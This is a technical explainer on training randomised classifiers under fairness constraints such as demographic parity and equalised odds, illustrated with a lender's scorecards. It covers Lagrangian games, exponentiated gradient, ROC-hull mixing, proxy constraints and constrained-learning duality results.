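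A version with one parameter can be checked by hand. Let $\theta$ range from $-1$ to $1$, with a loss of $-\theta^2$, and require $\theta$ to lie between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. The best feasible settings are $-1/2$ and $1/2$, each with a loss of $-1/4$. Whatever the multipliers, the Lagrangian is lowest at $-1$ or $1$. An even mixture of those two settings has a loss of $-1$ and an average $\theta$ of $0$, which satisfies both constraints. Each setting breaks one of the constraints, so the mixture is feasible only on average.

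A stable pair exists if the problem is convex and the ranges of the parameters and prices are convex, closed and bounded. Convexity means, roughly, that the average of two parameter settings never gives a worse loss or constraint value than the average of the values at those settings. Deep neural networks generally lack this property, but developers usually train them as if they had it. Cotter and colleagues warn against expecting such training to settle reliably on a stable pair, since there may be none.

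Suppose the developer starts the price at 0 and, in each round, trains the best model at the current price, then adds six times that model's gap to the price. Model A is best for the first four rounds, at prices of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The next increase takes the price to 1.2, where B is best. B's negative gap brings the price back to 0.9, where A is best again, and the two models alternate for as long as training continues. A smaller step narrows the swings in the price, but training still switches between A and B, and which one the lender gets depends on when training stops.

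The average over the rounds does converge. Of the first 100 rounds, 52 use A and 48 use B. A mixture with those weights has an error of 0.148 and a gap of 0.002, and over more rounds it approaches the even mixture. Many algorithms that train randomised classifiers are based on this kind of averaging.

The even mixture and a price of 1 form a mixed equilibrium, in which players may randomise. At that price both models have a total of 0.15, so the model player cannot improve on the mixture. The mixture has a gap of 0, so the price player gets 0.15 at any price. Such an equilibrium exists much more generally. Agarwal and colleagues note that the Lagrangian is linear in both the mixing probabilities and the prices. If the prices have a ceiling, both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets, so the minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The price player need not randomise, because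 a random price has the same effect as its average.

### How many models a mixture needs

A mixture of thousands of neural networks would be too unwieldy to use. Cotter and colleagues prove that with $m$ constraints, the best mixture needs at most $m+1$ models.

Take $T$ candidate models. Model $t$ has error $e_t$ and a value $g_{i,t}$ for constraint $i$, and the lender gives it probability $p_t$. The best probabilities solve a linear programme:

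$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \textstyle\sum_t p_t\,e_t\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_t p_t\,g_{i,t} \le c_i \quad (i = 1,\dots,m)\\
& \textstyle\sum_t p_t = 1, \qquad p_t \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The probabilities that satisfy these conditions, if any exist, form a bounded region with flat sides in $T$ dimensions, and a linear function reaches its minimum at one of the region's corners. Fixing a point in $T$ dimensions takes $T$ independent equations, so at least $T$ of the conditions hold with equality at a corner. One of these is the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most $m$ more come from the constraints. The other equalities, at least $T - m - 1$ of them, must have the form $p_t = 0$, so at most $m + 1$ models have a positive probability.

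A constraint that the mixture satisfies with strict inequality does not increase the number of models needed. Demographic parity with a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ consists of two inequalities, $\mathrm{SR}_a - \mathrm{SR}_b \le \varepsilon$ and $\mathrm{SR}_b - \mathrm{SR}_a \le \varepsilon$, but only one can be tight at a time, so two models are enough. Exact equalised odds consists of two equations for two groups and needs at most three models. For five groups, it consists of eight equations and needs at most nine models.

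For an infinite model family, Cotter and colleagues start from a mixed equilibrium. Every model in the mixture minimises the sum of its error and its constraint values, weighted by the equilibrium multipliers, so any other mixture of these models with the same constraint values has the same error. The constraint values form a point in $m$ dimensions, and any point in a convex hull in $m$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $m+1$ of the original points. A mixture of at most $m+1$ of the models can therefore match the original mixture's constraint values and error.

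In experiments from 2018, the final mixture often needed fewer models than the bound allowed. Cotter and colleagues trained linear models on US census data to predict who earns more than \$50,000 a year. They set four constraints, requiring the true positive rates for women, men, Black people and white people each to be at least 95% of the overall rate. They saved 100 models during training and solved the linear programme for the best weights. The solution gave weight to only three models, although the bound allowed five. This small mixture had a test error of 14.2%, compared with 14.4% for the weighted mixture of all 100 models produced by training. A model trained without constraints also had a test error of 14.2%, but its true positive rate for Black people was only 82% of the overall rate. On the test data, the small mixture narrowly missed the target for two groups, with 94.4% for women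 and 94.9% for Black people. In a second experiment, on images of handwritten digits, the solution gave weight to a single model.

The average over all rounds is still the usual starting point for theory. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved their training guarantee for such an average, not for the last model training produces.

### Equalised odds

Under equalised odds, the lender has to match two rates at once. Suppose it accepts members of group $a$ whose score exceeds a threshold, and four possible thresholds have these rates:

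| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 700 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 680 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 650 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The points for all thresholds form the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose the score predicts repayment less well in group $b$, where no rule with a false positive rate of 0.2 has a true positive rate above 0.6. To keep the false positive rate at 0.2, the lender must move group $a$ from (0.2, 0.8) down to (0.2, 0.6).

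Another threshold won't do it. A threshold high enough to bring group $a$'s true positive rate down to 0.6 also brings its false positive rate below 0.2. Hardt and colleagues solve the problem with a mixture. The lender can use the threshold of 700 with probability 2/3 and, with probability 1/3, ignore the score and accept the applicant with a 20% chance. The rates are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{FPR}_a &= \tfrac23(0.2) + \tfrac13(0.2) = 0.2\\
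\mathrm{TPR}_a &= \tfrac23(0.8) + \tfrac13(0.2) = 0.6.
\end{aligned}$$

An applicant with a score above 700 now has about a 73% chance of getting the loan, and one with a score below 700 has about a 7% chance. The 20% coin is a mixture of accepting everyone and rejecting everyone, so this solution uses three deterministic rules, which is the most needed to satisfy two equations.

Hardt and colleagues show that two thresholds are enough if the ROC curve is continuous. The lender could use the threshold of 650 with probability 2/3 and otherwise reject everyone, which is the same as setting a threshold above the highest score. This also gives $\tfrac23(0.3) = 0.2$ and $\tfrac23(0.9) = 0.6$. The error is the same as before, but nobody below 650 gets a loan, and everybody above it has a two-in-three chance.

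A fixed rule can reach the same point if the scores are continuous. The lender could accept only scores between 680 and 800. Subtracting the rates for a cutoff of 800 from those for a cutoff of 680 gives a false positive rate of 0.20 and a true positive rate of 0.60. Like the earlier rule that accepted only values between 0.35 and 0.65, this one is as accurate as the lottery but rejects the highest-scoring applicants, who here include 26% of the group's good borrowers. An applicant with a score of 810 could then get a loan by missing a payment, because that would lower their score into the accepted range.

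In general, the mixtures for each group fill the convex hull of its ROC curve, and equalised odds requires a point that lies in both hulls. At each false positive rate, the best such point is on the lower of the two hulls' upper edges, so both groups are limited to the true positive rate achievable for the group whose repayment is harder to predict. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive for lenders to build good predictors for every group. Others object to rejecting good borrowers at random to equalise errors.

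Fixed thresholds are sometimes enough. If the two ROC curves cross, the lender can use the crossing point, though it may be a poor trade-off between the two kinds of error. If the curves coincide, for example because the two groups' scores differ only by a constant shift, the lender can reach any point on them with a separate threshold for each group. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, and separate thresholds can always achieve that without randomising when the curves are continuous.

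Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, give the condition a deterministic classifier, threshold or not, must meet to satisfy equalised odds. Among people with the same true label, the inputs it accepts must have the same total probability in every group. They call this condition restrictive, and a rule chosen only for accuracy will usually violate it. They also prove that a randomised predictor can satisfy equalised odds under mild assumptions. But for two groups whose distributions have no atoms, the theorem of Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz lets a fixed rule replace the randomised one. The band from 680 to 800 is one such rule, which the lender excluded by deciding to use only thresholds.

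The performance of Hardt and colleagues' mixture depends on the score. If the score is the true probability of repayment given all the features and the group, no other classifier with equalised odds does better. If the score is close to that probability, the loss in performance is small. Tang and Zhang add that training with all the features under the constraint is never worse than correcting a finished score, and may be better.

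Researchers have since extended the geometric approach to other constraints. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) uses the convex hulls of the groups' ROC curves to choose target rates under several constraints at once, then adjusts an existing classifier to match those rates. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) addresses predictive parity, which Agarwal and colleagues had to exclude. It finds the best randomised classifier under this kind of constraint when the score takes finitely many values and is accurate on average within each group.

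### Strict error limits

Lenders estimate error rates from limited data, so a careful lender aims slightly below the legal limit. With a fixed rule, even a tiny safety margin can mean rejecting many more good borrowers. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, prove this for weighted votes between two classifiers. In their example, the limit on the false positive rate (the share of defaulters accepted) is 30%. One classifier rejects everyone, and the other accepts 30% of defaulters and 30% of good borrowers. Whenever the two disagree, the one with more weight decides, so the vote reproduces one of them. If the lender aims for a false positive rate of at most 29%, it has to reject everyone. It then turns away 100% of good borrowers instead of 70%, and more data would not help.

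Voting therefore cannot replace mixing. A lender who uses the second classifier with probability 29/30, and otherwise rejects the applicant, has a false positive rate of 29% and rejects 71% of good borrowers.

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) finds a similar problem when a classifier may decline to decide. The lender uses one rule to mark possible defaulters and another to mark possible good borrowers. The first rule may miss at most a share $\alpha_0$ of defaulters, and the second at most a share $\alpha_1$ of good borrowers. The lender refers applicants with both marks to a human and wants to refer as few as possible.

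Suppose both limits are 5% and there are only two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equally common overall. Among good borrowers, 95% have $x_1$ and 5% have $x_2$, and among defaulters the shares are reversed. The lender can mark $x_1$ as good and $x_2$ as bad, so that both errors are exactly 5% and it refers nobody. But if the errors must be strictly below 5%, each rule has to mark both inputs, and the lender refers everybody. Kalan and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any two limits below 50%.

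This counterexample depends on atoms, the obstacle from the previous section, rather than on a shortage of models, since the model family contains all four possible rules on two inputs. It also requires the best solution to meet both limits exactly. It proves that no guarantee for fixed rules can cover every distribution without some slack, but it doesn't show how often real data behave this way.

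Their randomised learner avoids the slack. It first trains two rules whose errors may exceed the limits by small amounts $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$, which shrink as the data grow. It then uses each trained rule with probability

$$q_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_j + \epsilon_j}$$

and otherwise replaces it with a rule that marks everyone. Marking everyone misses nobody, so the expected error is at most $q_j(\alpha_j + \epsilon_j) = \alpha_j$. The price is more referrals, but the expected increase is at most $\epsilon_0/\alpha_0 + \epsilon_1/\alpha_1$.

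With limits of 5% and a possible excess of half a percentage point, each $q_j$ is 10/11. In the two-input example, suppose training has found the rules that mark $x_1$ as good and $x_2$ as bad. The lender then refers about 9% of applicants on average instead of all of them, and both expected errors fall to about 4.5%.

The guarantee holds with high probability over the training data, and the errors are averages over the coin flips. If the lender flipped the coins once and kept the result, it would most likely end up with the trained rules, whose errors could be as high as 5.5%. Randomising also doesn't remove the need for data. Kalan and colleagues prove that even randomised learners cannot, in general, reduce the number of unnecessary referrals faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Their experiments used fixed models, mostly neural networks,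 with limits of 5%. Some went slightly over. On a dataset of spoken vowels, for example, the version with the fewest referrals averaged an error of 5.5% on one of the two classes.

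## How randomised classifiers are trained

The lender with two approved scorecards could work out the best mixture by hand. But a family such as all linear rules has infinitely many members, so training has to find both the few models worth mixing and the weight to give each. Agarwal and colleagues do this by refining the penalty adjustment that made training switch between models A and B. They call their method a reduction because it turns one constrained problem into a series of ordinary training runs that existing software can handle.

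### Exponentiated gradient

For each constraint $k$, let $v_k(h)$ be the amount by which model $h$ violates it on the training data. A negative value means that the model meets the constraint with room to spare. The developer chooses a step size $\eta$ and a budget $B$, which caps the sum of all the prices. Each constraint has a running score $\theta_k$ that starts at 0, and its price is

$$\lambda_k = B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_{j} e^{\theta_j}}.$$

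Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the prices from the current scores.
2. Use the prices to work out what accepting or rejecting each training example would cost.
3. Train a model $h_t$ that makes the total cost as low as possible.
4. Add $\eta\,v_k(h_t)$ to each score $\theta_k$.

The output is a mixture that gives every round's model equal weight. When a model violates a constraint, that constraint's score rises, and so does its share of the penalty budget. The 1 in the denominator leaves part of the budget unallocated, so all the penalties can fall towards zero if the models keep satisfying the constraints. The method is called exponentiated gradient because of the exponentials in the penalty formula.

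The second step is easiest to see for demographic parity. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's selection rate with the rate for all applicants, so every group has two constraints, one against a rate that is too high and one against a rate that is too low. Let $\lambda_g$ be the first price minus the second, and let $p_g$ be the group's share of the training data. Rejecting applicant $i$ costs $Y_i$, which is 1 for a good borrower and 0 for a defaulter. Accepting an applicant from group $g$ costs

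$$(1-Y_i) + \frac{\lambda_g}{p_g} - \sum_{g'}\lambda_{g'}.$$

Suppose the two groups are the same size and the lender accepts too many people from group $a$, so that $\lambda_a = 0.2$ and $\lambda_b = -0.2$. Accepting someone then costs 0.4 more in group $a$ and 0.4 less in group $b$. For each applicant, the algorithm takes the cheaper decision as the training label and the difference between the two costs as the weight:

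| Applicant | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group $a$, would repay | 0.4 | 1 | accept | 0.6 |
| Group $a$, would default | 1.4 | 0 | reject | 1.4 |
| Group $b$, would repay | −0.4 | 1 | accept | 1.4 |
| Group $b$, would default | 0.6 | 0 | reject | 0.6 |

With larger multipliers, some labels flip. When $\lambda_a = 0.6$ and $\lambda_b = -0.6$, the penalty is 1.2 for accepting a good borrower from group $a$ and 1 for rejecting one, so the training label becomes "reject", with a weight of 0.2. Any program that accepts weighted examples can do the training without information about the constraint. The final models don't need an applicant's group as an input either, because the group affects only the labels and weights used in training.

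For models A and B, with gaps of +0.05 and −0.05 and a limit of 0, the multiplier settles near 1. With $B = 4$ and $\eta = 2$, it starts at 2, where model B has the lower total of error and penalty. Each round with model B lowers the score by 0.1, and in round 12 the multiplier drops just below 1, where model A has the lower total. The algorithm then alternates between the two models. After 100 rounds it has used model A 45 times and model B 55 times, and the mixture has an error of 0.155 and a gap of −0.005.

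The algorithm decides when to stop by checking how much either player could gain by departing from the average of its past choices. The penalty player's best reply is to set every penalty to zero if the mixture satisfies all the constraints, and otherwise to put the maximum total penalty on the most violated one. Finding the model player's best reply takes one more training run, using the average penalties. In the example, neither player could gain more than about 0.0055 after 100 rounds.

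### How long it takes and what it guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the algorithm needs at most

$$\frac{4\rho^2B^2\log(|\mathcal K|+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds before neither player can gain more than $\nu$. Here $|\mathcal K|$ is the number of constraints, $B$ is the price budget, and $\rho$ is the largest absolute value of $v_k(h)$ for any model and constraint. The logarithm is natural. For models A and B, $\rho$ is 0.05, so reaching $\nu = 0.01$ with a budget of 4 takes at most about 1,100 rounds.

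For demographic parity between two groups, there are four constraints and $\rho$ is at most 2. With $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.05$, the worst-case bound is about a million rounds. Doubling $B$ or halving $\nu$ quadruples the bound, while going from two groups to 20 slightly more than doubles it.

On the training data, the final mixture's error is at most $2\nu$ above that of the best feasible mixture, and it violates no constraint by more than $(1+2\nu)/B$, where $B$ is the limit on the total penalty weight. The second guarantee holds because putting all of that weight on one constraint would penalise a violation of size $v$ by $Bv$. Near equilibrium, this penalty can exceed the mixture's reduction in error relative to the best feasible mixture by at most $2\nu$, and that reduction cannot exceed 1. Setting $B = 10$ therefore guarantees only that violations stay below about 0.1. Lowering that to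 0.01 requires $B$ to be about 100, which multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by 100.

New applicants add sampling error. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_g$ the number from group $g$, $\hat Q$ the trained mixture and $Q^*$ the most accurate feasible mixture for the whole population. If demographic parity allows a gap of $c$ between a group and the population, then with high probability

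$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{err}(\hat Q) &\le \mathrm{err}(Q^*) + 2\nu + \tilde O\bigl(n^{-1/2}\bigr)\\
\lvert \mathrm{SR}_g(\hat Q) - \mathrm{SR}(\hat Q)\rvert &\le c + \frac{1+2\nu}{B} + \tilde O\bigl(n_g^{-1/2}\bigr).
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and the dependence on the confidence level. The theorem assumes that the model family is not too flexible for the amount of data. Linear rules with bounded weights, for example, meet this condition. The developer must also loosen the constraints slightly during training so that sampling noise does not rule out $Q^*$.

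The guarantee is weakest for small groups. If a group has 400 of the 10,000 training examples, $n_g^{-1/2}$ is 0.05, while $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. To keep the optimisation error from exceeding the sampling error, the developer can let $B$ grow like $\sqrt n$ and $\nu$ shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. The bound on the number of rounds then grows like $n^2$.

These guarantees also assume that each round finds the best model in the family under the current constraint penalties, but real training software usually finds only a good one. Cotter and colleagues prove for a similar algorithm that if each round comes within a fixed amount of the lowest possible total of error and penalties, the guarantee on the final error weakens by only that amount.

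In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, covering incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. They used logistic regression and boosted decision trees. On test data, the mixtures generally matched or beat three older methods. One of these, Hardt and colleagues' correction of a finished score, reduced disparities to levels indistinguishable from zero but sometimes made more errors. It also requires each person's group when it makes a decision. The differences in accuracy were mostly small, because almost every method removed much of the disparity while adding few errors.

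### Searching a grid of prices

Agarwal and colleagues also offer a way to get a single deterministic model, in which the developer trains a model at each of many penalty settings and keeps the one with the preferred balance of error and disparity. For demographic parity with two groups, the settings differ in only one number, the extra penalty for accepting someone from group $a$. This determines the extra penalty for group $b$, because the average extra penalty over all applicants must be zero. Equalised odds needs two such numbers, one for good borrowers and one for defaulters.

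In the 2018 experiments, the grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data. Even a finer grid misses the best single model if, like model C in the previous section, that model doesn't have the lowest sum of error and weighted disparity at any weight. On the test data, however, the single models performed almost as well as the mixtures, probably because sampling noise was about as large as the benefit of mixing.

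The number of settings grows quickly with the number of groups. With four groups, demographic parity needs a three-dimensional grid and equalised odds a six-dimensional one. At 20 values per dimension, the first requires training 8,000 models and the second 64 million. Agarwal and colleagues judged that both grids would take too much computation, and used only exponentiated gradient on their dataset with four groups.

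### Constraints without a useful gradient

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires the loss to have a slope. Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants and lowers its threshold very slightly. Usually no decision changes, so the selection rate stays the same. When the threshold passes someone's score, the rate jumps by 0.1 percentage points. The graph of the rate is therefore a series of steps with a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust the parameters.

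The usual remedy is to replace the count with a smoother function. If the lender accepts scores above 0, it can count an applicant with score $s$ as

$$\max(0,\,1+s)$$

acceptances. This function, called a hinge, is never lower than the true count, so a model that meets a cap on the hinge version also meets the real cap. But the hinge can be much too strict. Suppose that among 100 defaulters, 95 score −2 and five score 3. The true false positive rate is 5%. The hinge counts each of the five as four acceptances, which gives 20%, and a lender with a 5% cap would keep changing a model that already complies.

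Cotter and colleagues noticed that only one of the two players needs a slope. The model player has to know how a small change in the parameters would affect the constraint, but the price player only has to know whether the current model satisfies it. In their method, the model player therefore uses a smooth stand-in, which they call a proxy constraint, while the price player counts actual decisions. Writing $\tilde v_k$ for the smooth version of the violation $v_k$, the two players have different objectives:

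$$\begin{aligned}
\text{model player minimises:}\quad & \lambda_0\,\mathrm{loss}(h) + \textstyle\sum_k \lambda_k\,\tilde v_k(h)\\
\text{price player maximises:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_k \lambda_k\,v_k(h).
\end{aligned}$$

The weights $\lambda_0, \lambda_1, \dots$ are non-negative and add up to 1. In the example with 100 defaulters, the player that sets the weights has no reason to put more weight on the false positive cap, because the true false positive rate is already within the cap.

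One player's gain is no longer the other's loss, and no efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of such games in general. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. The player choosing the model must do nearly as well as the best fixed model would have done in hindsight. The player setting the constraint weights must be unable to gain much by a consistent swap, such as moving all the weight it ever placed on one constraint to another.

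The mixture weights each round's model by the value of $\lambda_0$ in that round, rather than weighting all rounds equally. The player that sets $\lambda$ gains by putting weight on $\lambda_0$ when the model satisfies the constraints and by moving it elsewhere when the model violates them, so models that satisfy the constraints tend to get more weight.

The case for proxies rests on experiments, because the theoretical guarantees are limited. The mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints, but its error is only guaranteed to be close to that of the best model that satisfies the stricter proxy constraints. Using the hinge for both players would give the same guarantee. The convergence proof for the gradient-based algorithm also requires the loss and the proxies to be convex in the model's parameters, which excludes deep neural networks.

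### From 100 models to a few

Both training methods return a mixture with one entry per round, including early rounds when the Lagrange multipliers were far from their final values. In the example with models A and B, the first 11 rounds all used model B, which is why the mixture's error was 0.155 instead of 0.15. Cotter and colleagues keep the trained models but discard their weights in the mixture. They measure each model's error and constraint values on the training data, then solve the linear programme from the previous section, which keeps at most one more model than there are constraints. In the example, this gives models A and B equal weight.

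If no mixture of the saved models satisfies the constraints, the developer searches for the smallest slack, or loosening of the constraints, that allows one. The new mixture is at least as good on the training data as the original, because the linear programme also considers the original weights.

The 2018 experiment on census incomes, which produced the three-model mixture in the previous section, also compared proxies with the hinge. Cotter and colleagues trained each version for 5,000 steps on data with 120 yes-or-no features, with the same 95% target for every group. One version used the hinge for both players, and another used it only for the model player. The last four columns show each group's true positive rate as a percentage of the overall rate on the test data:

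| Version | Models | Test error | Women | Men | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Hinge for both players, all rounds | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 97.5% | 126% | 99.8% |
| Hinge for both players, reweighted | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Proxies, all rounds | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |
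| Proxies, reweighted | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

The constraints required the true positive rate for Black people to reach 95% of the overall rate. When both players used the hinge, the 100-model mixture overshot this, reaching 126%, and its error was about two percentage points higher than without constraints. With proxies, the rate ended close to 95%.

The small violations occurred because training stopped so close to the limit. On the training data, the reweighted proxy mixture had ratios of exactly 95.0% for both women and Black people, so small differences between the training and test data were enough to push both just below the target. The mixtures trained with the hinge for both players had enough margin to meet the target despite such differences. A developer who needs 95% on new data could use proxies and set a somewhat higher target in training.

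In the digit-recognition experiment, Cotter and colleagues trained a neural network on four datasets, each corrupted in a different way, to make the worst of the four losses as small as possible. This becomes a constrained problem if training minimises a number $\xi$ and requires each loss to be at most $\xi$. With four constraints, the linear programme's solution could have included up to five of the 100 saved models, but it included only one. That model's test errors on the four datasets were between 1.62% and 1.67%, compared with 1.96% to 2.15% for the mixture of all 100 and 1.75% to 1.92% for the final model from ordinary training on the combined data.

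A single model was probably enough because the network had the capacity to do well on all four training sets. The chosen model made almost no errors on any of them, so there was no trade-off for a mixture to balance. There was a trade-off in the census experiment, which used linear models.

### More than two labels

Many classifiers choose among more than two labels, such as one a lender might use to approve an application, reject it or refer it to a human. Three papers from December 2025 to June 2026 extend the training of randomised classifiers to such problems.

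*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, March 2026) keeps the four-step loop. Its version of demographic parity requires all groups to receive any given label at the same rate, so the developer doesn't have to name one label as favourable. In each round, the algorithm scores every label for each training example, combining accuracy with the current penalties for violating the fairness constraints. It usually relabels each example with its highest-scoring label and trains an ordinary weighted classifier. The output is again a randomised mixture of the models from all rounds.

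Relabelling loses some information when there are more than two labels. The training program receives one target label and one weight per example, so it treats all wrong labels as equally bad, even if the penalties for violating the constraints make one of them worse. The convergence theorem still holds, but only with the resulting shortfall added to its bound.

Boubekraoui and colleagues also train for demographic parity and equalised odds at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues' formulation already allowed this, but their experiments imposed one requirement at a time. On three datasets with binary labels, Boubekraoui and colleagues' combined version reduced all three measures of disparity compared with plain logistic regression. Training for demographic parity alone made two of the measures worse on census income data. The combined version usually did slightly worse on any one measure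 than a version trained specifically for that measure.

On seven datasets with more than two labels, the method always reduced disparity. In 19 of 21 comparisons, at least one version was better than logistic regression on fairness or F1 score without being worse on the other. Predictions became somewhat less accurate on the two datasets with the most labels. With boosted trees, the method produced more of the best trade-offs than a rival that adjusts the training data, but with random forests the rival produced more. These experiments capped the total weight on constraint violations at 20, and at that cap the general guarantee still permits violations of just over five percentage points beyond the tolerance.

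Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) replace the separate weighted classifier with gradient descent on a single smooth loss. The loss is a version of cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural networks, with weights that depend on the constraints' Lagrange multipliers. They prove that if the scores can be any function of the input, minimising this loss leads to the same decisions as minimising the true Lagrangian at those multipliers. This may not hold for a limited model family. Each round takes a few gradient steps and then updates the multipliers using the model's actual rates.

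The output is again a randomised average over the rounds. After $T$ rounds with $K$ constraints, the distance from equilibrium is at most the average training shortfall plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{K/T}$. The corresponding term for exponentiated gradient grows with $K$ only as $\sqrt{\log K}$. This slower growth helps when there are many groups and labels, because each combination of the two adds a constraint.

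### Correcting a finished model

Zhang and colleagues' second method, like the one that Chzhen and colleagues published in December 2025, leaves a trained model alone and changes how its predictions become decisions. Both methods first estimate the probability of each label. For an input $x$ and a possible decision $a$, let $\mathrm{cost}(x,a)$ be the expected loss plus the priced contributions to the constraints. The rule then chooses $a$ with probability

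$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{cost}(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{cost}(x,a')}}.$$

This formula, called a softmax, defines the randomised classifier directly by its probabilities, so there is no list of models to store. The parameter $\beta$ sets how random the classifier is, and a high value puts nearly all the probability on the decision with the lowest loss.

Without the softmax, an optimal rule randomises only where decisions tie exactly, and estimated probabilities seldom tie exactly even where the true ones do. The softmax also makes finding the constraints' Lagrange multipliers a smooth convex problem. Gradient descent can solve it using unlabelled data, because the estimated probabilities take the place of labels. The softmax adds little to the expected loss. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities and multipliers are exact, the increase is at most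 $\log(K)/\beta$, where $K$ is the number of possible decisions.

In theory, $\beta$ can grow almost in proportion to the number $T$ of unlabelled examples. With $T = 10{,}000$, the recommended $\beta$ is about 94. If the losses of two decisions differ by 0.05, the rule chooses the one with the lower loss 99% of the time. If they differ by only 0.01, it does so 72% of the time. The expected violation of the constraints shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt T$, apart from errors in the estimated probabilities. The guarantees don't assume continuous data, so they also cover populations with atoms.

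In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, a very high $\beta$ also has a drawback, because their bounds multiply some estimation errors by $\beta$. For users who need a fixed rule, they suggest always taking the most likely decision or, with their in-training method, training one more model with the average penalty weights. That model can violate the constraints, just as A or B does at a penalty weight of 1, and Zhang and colleagues accept a mild violation or some loss of accuracy.

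Both methods were tested on census incomes with two labels and on three datasets with four or more labels: exam results, another set of incomes, and photographs of faces. Overall, both gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the other methods tested, and the in-training method had the larger advantage. The comparison left out Agarwal and colleagues' method because it handles only two labels. Applying the correction after the in-training method generally gave results between those of each method alone.

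Chzhen and colleagues' experiments were smaller. In one, a classifier could decline to decide on at most a set share of cases, which ranged from 1.25% to 20%. They used about 2,000 examples from each of two datasets, one on crime rates in US communities and one on incomes. Their general method performed about as well as one designed specifically for this task, and using 800 unlabelled examples instead of 100 helped only slightly. A deterministic version that always takes the most likely decision also performed similarly to the specialised method, though their theory does not cover it.

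## When one trained model is enough

Developers of neural networks seldom keep a mixture. They train with multipliers and save the last model or the best one, which often comes close enough to meeting the constraints. A lender with only two approved scorecards can't rely on this, but a large network can represent so many rules that one may match the best mixture. Since 2020, Luiz Chamon, Alejandro Ribeiro and their co-authors have worked out conditions under which this happens. In their work, a model outputs a score, and the objective and constraints are average losses computed from that score. Error and selection rates are special cases in which the loss jumps between 0 and 1 as the score crosses a threshold.

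Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, start by defining success. With probability at least $1-\delta$, training should return a model whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the lowest feasible loss and which exceeds no limit by more than $\epsilon$. They argue that constraints make this no harder than ordinary learning. Up to a constant factor, the developer needs

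$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples for the objective and for each constraint, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a model family is. The method is to pick the model with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy the constraints on the training data.

*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this method can fail. Suppose the best model has a false positive rate exactly at a 5% cap. Its measured rate in a random sample will be above 5% about half the time, however large the sample, and the developer will then reject it. In the paper's counterexample, with two models and two constraints, sampling noise always rules out the model with a loss of 1/16 and leaves the one with a loss of 1/8. Loosening the limits slightly during training, as Agarwal and colleagues do, avoids this. The bigger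 obstacle is that even finding a neural network that satisfies the constraints can be computationally difficult. Both papers therefore use the Lagrangian, which needs only ordinary training runs.

### Searching over all functions

Suppose first that the lender could use any function of the input. Chamon and colleagues prove that the Lagrangian then has no duality gap, even if the losses are not convex, under four conditions:

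- There are finitely many labels.
- Among people with the same label, the inputs have no atoms. This must hold for every population on which the lender imposes a constraint.
- The set of functions is "decomposable", meaning that the lender may use one function on some inputs and another function on the rest.
- Some function satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

If all the losses are convex in the score, only the last condition is needed.

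Decomposability replaces the lottery. With the two scorecards, it would let the lender apply model A to some applicants and model B to the others. If the last two digits of an applicant's income are unrelated to everything else, using A for 00 to 49 and B for 50 to 99 gives an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0, the same as the even mixture. By Lyapunov's theorem, a suitable split exists whenever the data have no atoms.

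### What a real model family adds

A neural network with a fixed number of parameters is not decomposable, but it may come close to a set of functions that is. Let $\nu$ be the largest average distance between a function in that set and the nearest function that the network can represent. Chamon and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\lvert P^\star-\hat D^\star\rvert \;\le\; (1+\Delta)\,(M\nu+\bar\zeta).$$

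Here $P^\star$ is the lowest loss of any feasible model in the family, and $\hat D^\star$ is the best lower bound that the Lagrangian gives on the training data. The other symbols measure different sources of error:

- $\bar\zeta$ covers sampling error. It shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the size of the smallest sample, so a small group can dominate it.
- $\nu$ covers the limits of the family, and $M$ is the most that a loss can change per unit of change in the score.
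- $\Delta$ is the size of the multipliers, which is large when a slight loosening of the constraints would lower the loss a lot.

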